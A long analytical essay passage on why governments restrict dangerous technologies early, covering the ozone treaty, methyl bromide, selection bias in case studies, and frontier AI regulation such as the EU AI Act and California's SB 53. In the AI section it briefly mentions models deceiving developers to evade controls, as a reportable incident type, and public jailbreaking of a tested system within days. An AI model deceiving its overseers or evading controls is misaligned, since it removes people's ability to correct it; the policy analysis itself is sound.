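Orszag and Dinan, of the Congressional Budget Office, accepted that countries weigh costs and benefits but thought Sunstein had used the wrong measure of benefits. The damage estimates he used turned a small chance of losing a quarter of the world's income into a modest, certain loss. A government might pay much more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance. They also noted that paying China to cut emissions would make an agreement more attractive to China but less so to the United States.

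These replies weaken Sunstein's argument more as a general theory than as an explanation of the ozone treaty. Officials could change their assumptions about the discount rate, the value of a life or other countries' participation and still find that the benefits of acting on ozone exceeded the costs. For the Kyoto Protocol, the result depended on the method of analysis, which left more room for ideology and lobbying.

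### The scientists' network

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the main credit for the agreement's success to a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers, which he called an epistemic community. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. According to UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, the network included Rowland and Molina in California, Michael McElroy at Harvard and Robert Watson at NASA. It also included European scientists such as Paul Crutzen and Joseph Farman, and two American diplomats, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick.

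Members collected evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them write policies. Some used persuasion, as when McElroy told Congress in October 1987 that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible for the change over Antarctica. Others held positions that let them make policy themselves. Haas argues that the network mattered most through its influence on the United States and DuPont, because their change in position altered the situation for other governments and firms.

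The thesis predicts that countries will act sooner and ask for more where members of the network have access to power, and that they will change their positions when the evidence changes. The United States' early lead fits this prediction, since most of the network worked there. Britain fits too, because its government toughened its policy after its ozone review group reported in 1987 and 1988. But ICI, the main British producer, was also beginning to see a market in substitutes, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to scientists and how much to business.

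Counting Benedick, a senior American negotiator, as a member of the network also makes it partly true by definition that the network influenced American policy. A stronger test would identify members before they took office and check whether they behaved differently from other officials in the same jobs.

Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that scientific knowledge does not by itself determine policy. She argued that officials who chose how to present the science often had more influence than the researchers who produced it. Models in the mid-1980s predicted fairly small ozone losses if emissions stayed level. EPA staff instead emphasised how much chlorine was building up in the atmosphere, which made large cuts look necessary even without a precise forecast of ozone loss.

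Much of the record supports Litfin. American and European governments had access to the same research for about a decade and drew opposite conclusions from it. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise between the American and European proposals, although scientists did expect it to keep ozone loss small. The models also depended on assumptions that were not about the atmosphere, such as how fast CFC emissions would grow. Haas cites a comparison in which raising the assumed growth rate from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year increased the projected harm to health by 90 percent. But framing had limits, since EPA staff could not have made the chlorine argument without a well-tested theory of how chlorine destroys ozone.

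Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on formal assessments, in which a large group of scientists reviews all the evidence and issues a joint judgement. Individual studies rarely settled disputes, because each side could quote the ones that supported its position. That became harder in 1986, when NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a three-volume international review, which concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses. In 1987, the UN Environment Programme brought modellers together to compare the effects of different controls.

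The dates support Parson. The 1986 review came before both the State Department's principles and the treaty, and DuPont gave up CFCs within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report in March 1988. That report came six months after the Montreal signing, so it can explain only the later tightening of the treaty, although Sunstein lists the panel among the assessments that prepared the way for Montreal. Assessments alone also can't be sufficient, since governments set up an international panel to assess climate science in 1988 and the United States still stayed out of Kyoto.

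### When companies disagree

Falkner and others start from the fact that an industry is rarely united. A rule that hurts some firms may help their competitors, suppliers or customers, and this gives governments allies within the industry. In this view, the ozone treaty became possible when the industry split over regulation, and DuPont's change of position in 1986 was the most important part of that split.

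The EPA's analysis shows how much the interests of CFC producers and users could differ. A quota would make CFCs scarce and raise their price, transferring between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from buyers to other parts of the economy by 2000. If the government gave the quotas to producers, they would receive this money and could earn more by delaying substitutes. On pessimistic assumptions, a one-year delay would add $2.7 billion to the transfers, and a two-year delay more than $10 billion. Users wanted alternatives soon. If a few groups, including hospitals, solvent users and makers of car air conditioners, cut their use quickly, the cost to society by 2000 would fall from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion.

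According to the business thesis, a government's position follows that of its leading firms, as Britain's did when ICI stopped defending CFCs and began developing substitutes. This explains the differences between countries' positions better than science does, because the countries had access to the same science.

Conflict between firms helps explain how a restriction passed and what form it took. It explains less well why the industry split, since DuPont changed its position largely because it expected regulation anyway. Voters, scientists and regulators had already made some restriction likely.

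### Methyl bromide under the same treaty

Methyl bromide is a useful test because it came under the same treaty, with the same trade rules and system of expert panels. Farmers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Members added it to the treaty in 1992, and developed countries later agreed to stop most uses by 2005. They could request exemptions for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use.

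Gareau, in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance*, followed the dispute over methyl bromide at treaty meetings from 2003 to 2006. He argues that the United States undermined the treaty to protect its own industry, especially Californian agriculture. Growers there competed with farms in Mexico, which had until 2015 to stop using the gas because it was classed as a developing country. Unlike DuPont earlier, the Californian growers did not expect to profit from selling a replacement, and no single substitute worked equally well for every crop and soil.

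The business thesis explains this outcome best. The treaty's design and its expert panels had not changed, so neither could have been enough to produce the success with CFCs. A national cost-benefit calculation might still have favoured ending methyl bromide use, but the losses were concentrated among growers while the benefits were spread across the population.

The comparison is imperfect because oceans also release methyl bromide, which made it harder to estimate how much a ban on farm use would help. The growers delayed the phase-out by more than a decade, but the exemptions shrank over time, and the last one for American strawberry fields ended in 2016.

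### Did democracies act sooner?

Two statistical studies looked for an effect of democracy itself. In *Political Institutions and Pollution Control* (1992), Roger Congleton compared 118 countries and found that democracies were more likely to have signed the ozone agreements. He argued that an authoritarian ruler takes a larger share of national income than an ordinary voter, and so personally loses more when regulation reduces that income. He also argued that a ruler who may not stay in power long has less reason to care about distant benefits.

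James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied emissions cuts rather than treaty signatures. Among 61 countries, the richer and politically freer ones made larger cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. Many countries cut emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty largely recorded what countries were willing to do voluntarily. Sunstein doubts that the early cuts prove this, because governments and firms already knew that binding limits were coming.

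Neither study can fully separate democracy from income. Rich countries, most of which were democracies, could afford substitutes more easily, had most of the companies able to make them, and used more CFCs, so they had more to cut. Controlling for income in a regression doesn't fully solve this problem, because few of the large users of CFCs in the 1980s were poor democracies or rich dictatorships.

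Democracy also can't explain the long disagreement between the United States and Western Europe, since both sides were democratic. Among large developing countries, China joined the treaty in 1991, a year before democratic India, and both joined after its members had created the Multilateral Fund.

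## 1990 to 2023: what can be learned when only successes are studied

The ozone agreement had so many favourable conditions that it is hard to tell which ones explain it. Adding the other four cases doesn't solve this problem, because a condition that all five successes share might be just as common among warnings that governments ignored.

Selection bias is error that arises when researchers choose cases in a way related to their outcome. Survivorship bias is the kind that comes from seeing only the cases that lasted or succeeded. Suppose that 100 warnings about dangerous technologies led to 10 early restrictions, and that all 10 of those technologies had a cheap substitute. The other 90 could look like either of these columns:

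| | Substitutes rare among failures | Substitutes universal among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with a substitute | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Failures with a substitute | 10 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Chance of early restriction with a substitute | 10 in 20 | 10 in 100 |
| Chance without one | 0 in 80 | No such cases |

A substitute makes a large difference in the first column, while in the second there is no sign that it matters. A historian who studies only the successes would find a substitute every time in either case, and so couldn't tell from this which column is true.

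### Three arguments on a wider sample

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that this problem affects real research. She tested three respected arguments, which rested on selected cases, against more evidence.

One argument, drawn from studies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, was that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. All five grew fast while keeping their unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or state-controlled unions, or severe violence against workers), then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression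 went with slightly slower growth. East Asia grew unusually fast, so specialists who studied only that region got much the same result as if they had picked countries for their growth.

Theda Skocpol had used the revolutions in France, Russia and China to argue that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with roughly that structure and looked at wars in which they were invaded or lost territory. Only one of these eight defeats, Bolivia's, brought a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat.

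The third argument depended on when the study ended. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that Chile's inflation would fade as rival groups learned that pushing up wages and prices was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after two unusually good years, and the later figures show no such learning. End dates also matter in studies of early action. A historian writing in 1960 would probably have called the nuclear test moratorium a success, and a historian of the Biological Weapons Convention writing in 1978 would have missed the secret Soviet programme.

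Geddes did not claim to have disproved any of these theories. The Latin American countries were not a random sample, and a fuller analysis of growth might still find some effect of repression.

### What one case can show

Geddes accepted that studies of selected cases are good for finding out how something came about and suggesting causes, but thought they could not test the theories they produced. Defenders of case studies reply that one case can contain a great deal of evidence. They use process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through documents, dates and testimony to see whether a proposed cause was at work. Similarly, a fire investigator can work out how a fire started from the burn marks, without inspecting buildings that did not burn.

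Several findings about the five cases rest on this kind of evidence and do not need a sample of failures. The 1969 minutes do not mention the dead sheep in Utah, which counts against the sheep as a direct cause of Nixon's decision. The timing of DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs suggests that the Ozone Trends Panel's report helped prompt it.

But process tracing can't show how often the same cause would work elsewhere. It also depends on what people wrote down or chose to remember, and officials have reasons to describe their motives favourably. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that case studies also informally use background cases. A judgement that DuPont acted unusually fast, for example, relies on an idea of how companies normally behave. If that idea comes from other famous successes, the judgement has the same selection problem.

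Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should concern even researchers who don't want to generalise. One danger they name is "complexification based on extreme cases". An extreme outcome often requires several lucky circumstances as well as the main cause, so someone who studies only extreme outcomes may give those circumstances too much credit. The ozone treaty is an obvious case where this mistake could occur, because so many explanations have been given for it.

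### Collections of late action

The European Environment Agency has collected cases of failure. Its first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, including one on asbestos. The case studies highlighted costly inaction and ignored warnings, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) includes CFCs among its cases of late action. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. But the same case can also count as early action, because governments limited CFCs before most of the expected damage.

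The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covered more hazards, which the editors chose with their advisers. Most of the cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. These cases were also selected by outcome, but they supply the failures that a list of successes lacks.

Leaded petrol shows that having a substitute does not guarantee early action. In 1925, many American experts warned that adding lead to petrol would harm people's health, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available that experts considered cleaner. The United States chose lead anyway, and other countries followed. Governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s, when leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. However, the alcohol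 additive may not have been as cheap as lead. Unlike with CFCs, there was also almost no research independent of the industry for several decades.

The mass poisoning in Minamata, Japan, shows that an alarming event is not enough either. In 1956 officials identified a severe disease among people who ate fish from the bay, and investigators attributed it to waste from a chemical factory owned by Chisso. The government neither stopped the discharge nor banned eating the fish. It did not concede that the factory's methylmercury was the cause until 1968, after Chisso had stopped using the process that produced it. By September 2011 there were 2,273 officially recognised patients.

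The agency also found that businesses were slow to act and sometimes obstructive across its cases of harm to health. But if companies usually resist, their resistance explains little about which warnings fail, just as a condition found in every success explains little if failures share it. CFC manufacturers also resisted for years, and governments restricted CFCs anyway.

### How many warnings were wrong

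Collections of ignored warnings leave out rules against dangers that never existed. While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* found 88 alleged false alarms in the literature. It counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

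| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Acting on one risk could create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a product or technology. The swine flu campaign was the most harmful. The government suspended it over a possible link to a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came.

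Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures don't fully support this, because more than a third of the cases are undecided and some of those may turn out to be harmless. Most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of regulation, so the study is a test of those critics' claims and can't be used to estimate the error rate of precautionary rules in general.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to estimating an error rate by starting from warnings. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in 1977. With another generation of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

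This share of errors is much higher than the one Hansen and Tickner found, partly because Mazur counted mistaken warnings whether or not a government acted on them. His sample is also fairer in one respect, since Lawless drew up the list before science had settled many of the disputes. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference. The early warnings about CFCs and recombinant DNA came from working scientists, so by this measure they were more likely than most to be right.

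### A hundred risks drawn at random

The most careful attempt to sample cases fairly was made for a different question, whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more cautiously. Earlier studies had mostly compared a few prominent cases. Some scholars concluded from those cases that the United States was stricter in the 1970s and early 1980s, but that Europe had since become stricter.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, first listed the risks that might have been regulated. They collected almost 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, removed those that were vague or not really risks, and merged duplicates. This left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random. The list alone took a postdoctoral researcher and six part-time assistants about a year.

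Two researchers then scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year counted as +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equal or impossible to compare. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score, so that weak evidence would count for less.

The average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the confidence ratings and −0.02 without them, and neither differed significantly from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the shift was equivalent to a switch from stricter US to stricter European regulation for 3 to 6 percent of risks. A third of the risks showed no difference in any year, though the researchers had found no regulations at all for 12 of the 100. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of a later book from the same project, also describes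 precaution on both sides of the Atlantic as occasional and selective.

The prominent cases had therefore suggested a much clearer pattern than the random sample supported, so generalising from five famous restrictions could also mislead. But the study can't replace those cases. Hammitt and colleagues did not establish when each risk first became known, so they could not measure how quickly governments responded to warnings. They gave every risk equal weight and compared the text of rules, not their enforcement. The sample contained only one risk in the "global" category, and any random sample will include few catastrophic risks because such risks are rare.

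### Technologies that nobody built

Another bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but largely forget technologies that nobody built. Some decisions against a technology left no public record, and others look in hindsight as if people simply recognized that the technology would never have worked.

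Maas's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by Edward Teller and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas later described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further study.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar catalogue of technologies that people had incentives to pursue but did not. It lists CFCs, human genetic engineering, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction among the plausible cases it has yet to investigate.

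Many of these technologies may have been unviable, in which case nobody restrained anything. Maas accepts that this was apparently the reason in some cases, and that others ended because of cost, infighting or political upheaval. He attributes only "a few" to concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure. Some of his explanations also look doubtful. He says early electric cars declined because people preferred petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the limited range of early batteries could explain much of the decline.

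One test of the objection is whether anyone else built the technology under similar conditions. Nuclear weapons pass easily, since Britain, France, Israel and India built them while Sweden stopped. Biological weapons also pass, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States ended its own. Nobody built Teller's bomb, which could be because countries showed restraint or because they had no use for it. By this test, the 160 are leads to investigate, and probably far fewer are true cases of restraint.

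The test can't separate cases cleanly, because a technology can work and still not be worth having. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were feasible but added little to a nuclear arsenal. Much of the recorded restraint involves technologies like this, and it provides little evidence of what governments would do with one they badly wanted.

Maas's and Geddes's arguments are compatible because they address different mistakes. People underestimate how often restraint happens when they overlook cases of it, which is Maas's point, and they misjudge why it happens when they leave out failures, which is Geddes's. Longer lists of successes would correct only the first mistake.

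### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

A restriction that works prevents the harm that would have justified it, so a prevented disaster can leave the same record as an imaginary one. Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms include the destruction of the ozone layer, which they classify as a real risk. The example is imperfect because critics called it a false alarm in 1994, before the ozone layer had begun to recover, and were disputing the science more than being misled by the treaty's success.

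Researchers can sometimes tell whether early action prevented a disaster or the danger was always small. They do this by measuring the mechanism or by watching what happens when exposure changes. Aircraft measured chlorine compounds inside the ozone hole. Children's blood lead fell along with lead in the air as countries phased out leaded petrol. Later experiments with recombinant DNA suggested that the original danger had been small. No such measurement exists for the nuclear wars that might have followed if 25 countries had acquired nuclear weapons.

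This uncertainty affects any count of successes, which may include early restrictions that prevented nothing and omit warnings that prevented a great deal but are now listed as false alarms.

### The catastrophes missing from the record

No historian could study a case in which civilisation was destroyed. Suppose the world had faced five dangers, each with a one in five chance of ending civilisation. Civilisation would survive all five only about a third of the time, but every surviving historian would count five escapes out of five, just as they would if the dangers had been trivial. Researchers on extinction risk call this effect an anthropic shadow. Maas, in the Verfassungsblog essay, compares the missing record of unbuilt technologies to it.

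The problem applies only to disasters that would leave almost nobody to record them. A laboratory epidemic, a regional nuclear war or severe ozone loss would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of those events is still evidence, though limited. Of the five cases, the problem matters most for nuclear weapons.

It also distorts the record of late action. Leaded petrol, asbestos and the poisoning at Minamata did great harm, but governments could still correct them decades later. Every late response in the agency's volumes was to a danger that people could survive, so these cases make delay look less harmful than it would be for a danger that allowed no second attempt.

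### How much weight five cases can bear

Five cases are most useful for showing that a condition is unnecessary, because one success without it is enough. The rules on recombinant DNA came without a focusing event, an industry to win over or a security argument, so none of those three conditions is necessary for early action in general.

It is much harder to learn anything from a condition that all five cases share. If half of all warnings had the condition, regardless of outcome, the chance of finding it in all five cases would be about 3 percent. If 90 percent of warnings had it, the chance would be 59 percent. Nobody knows the share for any of the five candidate conditions. Looking for several conditions also makes a coincidence more likely. With five unrelated conditions, each present in 70 percent of warnings, the chance that at least one would appear in all five cases is about 60 percent.

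Only substitutes and elite consensus come close to appearing in all five cases, and only if both are defined broadly. "Substitute" has to cover underground explosions, American protection, nuclear weapons, weakened bacteria and pump sprays. Elite consensus partly describes the outcome, because binding restrictions seldom pass without it. The cases also influenced one another and nearly all involved the United States, so they provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

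Comparisons with close failures deserve more weight than the five successes do on their own. The same governments accepted a limited test ban and rejected a full one. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas, and the treaty that ended CFC production within a few years took far longer to end that of methyl bromide. In each pair, much of the politics was the same but the outcome differed, so it is reasonable to look for causes in the remaining differences. Even these comparisons can't show how likely the next warning is to lead to a restriction, because none of these catalogues counts the warnings of catastrophe that led to none.

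## 2023 to 2026: what it would cost to restrain frontier AI, and whether a substitute exists

Nobody knows yet whether the warnings about frontier AI will prove right, and democracies have so far responded mostly with disclosure rules. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained enforcement powers a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is milder than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).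 New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. Congress had set no general rules for private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

| Law | In force | Training computation covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
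| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, plus registration, with reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |

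None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets each large developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, then requires it to follow them. Developers must report four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual death, injury or other harm. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but does not need approval. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

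According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. That makes it more like the 1985 Vienna Convention, which promoted ozone research without limiting CFCs, than the Montreal Protocol. The EU's power to order a developer to reduce a risk comes closest to a binding restriction.

### The nuclear and ozone models

Several proposals for stricter rules copy older agreements. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check how countries regulate frontier AI. A separate agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries that passed the check import advanced chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows from the ozone agreements the idea of signing first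 and settling the harder terms later. The ozone negotiators postponed the limits themselves, but Finke would impose a limit at once, because AI moves much faster, and postpone the decision on when to relax it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies and is hard for outsiders to detect. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, help identify approaches that are likely to fail and get people to take ambitious proposals seriously. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a nuclear-style agreement would work for AI.

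One of the warnings comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China would probably see an AI agreement that froze the American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

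Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance suits AI that could do serious harm, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier AI still depends on such assets. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But other features that helped earlier restraint are weak for AI:

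- Biological weapons added little to an arsenal that already had nuclear ones. AI is useful in almost every military task.
- Recombinant DNA had almost no industry in 1974. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
- Instruments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one.
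- Making plutonium remained difficult for decades. Training a model of a given ability gets easier every year.

### What a limit would cost

The companies have a great deal to lose. Belfield projected in 2024 that a single training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data centre would draw as much power as a city of a million people, and the cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies investing on this scale are counting on products that do not exist yet, so a limit on stronger models would threaten their business even if current sales continued.

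For everyone else, most of the cost would be lost economic growth. SB 53's preamble mentions medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as fields that could benefit from AI, and Ziosi describes striking recent advances in mathematics and coding. Finke assumes that unrestricted development would bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth, but does not estimate its size.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a limit on frontier AI reduced American growth by half a percentage point a year for five years. Output would be 0.5 percent lower in the first year and about 2.5 percent lower in the fifth. Together the losses would equal about 7.5 percent of one year's output, or roughly $2.3 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. The EPA put the American cost of the CFC limits at $21 billion in 1985 dollars, or about $60 billion today. The AI limit would cost more than 30 times as much. Even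 if it reduced growth by only a tenth of a point a year, it would cost several times as much as the CFC limits.

The military value of frontier AI is harder to estimate. Ziosi reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, which is useful both for breaking into an enemy's systems and for protecting one's own. A government that gave up this ability while its rivals kept it would have no obvious replacement. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States still had nuclear ones. The state laws avoid the problem by excluding the federal government's lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk.

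### Why a limit gets harder to hold

Most proposals limit the computation used in training, because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. But Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for an enforceable pause, warn that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After *t* years:

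computation needed = original amount ÷ 2ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. A developer that stayed just below a limit of 10²⁶ could by then build a model that would take 32 times as many operations today, so an unchanged legal limit would lose most of its effect.

Regulators could lower the computing threshold, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less computation. The European Commission can already revise the EU threshold without a new law, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. But each reduction would bring more developers under the rule, perhaps including universities and small companies. Belfield's plan depends on regulating only five to ten very large companies, and he accepts that the case for it weakens if training methods improve a lot or developers can spread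 training over many sites.

Some of the earlier restrictions became easier to maintain over time, because CFC substitutes improved and cheap enriched uranium made a Swedish bomb more expensive. With AI, falling costs make more people able to break a limit.

### Possible substitutes

Substitutes for CFCs did much the same job at a price most buyers could afford, and companies such as DuPont could sell them. Each candidate substitute for frontier AI does worse on at least one of these points.

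Narrower systems built for one purpose, such as forecasting wildfires, could match a general model on some tasks and might cost less to run. SB 53 would not apply to them, since it covers only models designed for general use. But one general model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters, so replacing it would take many systems, each with its own data and training. Today's leading developers would also lose much of their advantage over specialist firms. Some narrow systems, such as those that design proteins, can also be dangerous. Still, narrow systems could replace part of what general models do, and it also took more than one substitute to replace CFCs.

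Developers could more easily sell AI that only gives advice and cannot run programs, send messages or spend money by itself. They already have the models and would only need to remove permissions. Customers would lose much of the labour savings, because a person would have to carry out each step.

The protection would also be uneven. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from any of three causes: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A model that only gives advice is less likely to commit crimes or evade control, but it could help just as much with a weapon. Customers could also connect it to software that automatically follows its advice.

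Keeping existing models and forgoing stronger ones would take nothing away from today's users. AI companies could go on selling the models they have, but competitors would catch up and prices would probably fall, so the business would be much less attractive than the one investors have paid for. Existing models would also remain dangerous, in part because they can exploit software flaws.

Slower release would give customers the same service later, and some companies now propose a waiting period. Companies can tolerate the delay if their competitors wait too, and it gives testers time to find ways the model could be misused. Delay does less to prevent accidents inside the company, which could use the unreleased model to build the next one in the meantime. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but it does not restrict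 that use.

The ideal substitute would be a strong model with reliable built-in limits, similar to the weakened bacteria that let biologists continue most of their research. Finke describes a research programme that aims to extract the algorithms inside a model and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Many developers treat this as unachievable. Testing is easier but provides weaker evidence of safety. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

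### The payoff table applied to AI

Applying the EPA's payoff table to AI requires invented numbers, but it shows which assumptions matter. Let 100 units equal one year of a country's national output, and suppose that:

- a country that continues frontier development gains 10;
- if only one side continues, it gains another 5 and the side that stopped loses 5;
- a catastrophe costs each side 1,000, or ten years' output;
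- if everyone stops, the risk disappears.

The table gives the expected result for one country, which is its gains and losses from competition minus 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if all continue | Cut in that chance if one side stops | All stop | Only this country stops | Only the others stop | All continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | One fifth | 0 | −9 | +11 | +5 |
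| 1.5% | One fifth | 0 | −17 | +3 | −5 |
| 5% | One fifth | 0 | −45 | −25 | −40 |
| 5% | One half | 0 | −30 | −10 | −40 |

If the risk is 0.5 percent, each country does better by continuing whatever the others do, and even a joint halt would be a mistake. At 1.5 percent, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and each would be tempted to cheat on a joint halt. At 5 percent, if one side's halt cuts the risk by a fifth, each country does best by doing what the others do. An agreement would then hold as long as everyone trusted it, so verification would matter more than punishment. If one side's halt cut the risk by half, a country would gain by stopping alone, as the EPA found the United States would gain by acting alone on CFCs.

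With these numbers, stopping alone is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. If it does not lower the chance at all, it costs 15 units however likely the catastrophe is. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than losing ten years' output, so it would justify restraint at much lower probabilities. Larger benefits from AI, such as cures for common diseases, would raise the probability needed to justify restraint.

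How much one country's halt would reduce the risk is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. Every ton of CFCs that Americans did not release meant less chlorine in the stratosphere, whatever other countries did. With AI, a single dangerous system built anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so if American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the halt might delay a dangerous system by little more than that. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depend on American advances and slowed down without them. A halt could also backfire by closing the gap between the two countries. Hatz cites work by Stafford and colleagues, who modeled technology races and found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

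### A partial limit and a way out

A limit on training computation that allowed existing models to stay in use would be a compromise much like the 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground testing. Finke considers such a limit, signed by the NATO countries and China, and accepts that it would not halt progress, because better data and methods would keep improving the models. As in 1963, the features that would make the limit acceptable would also make it less effective.

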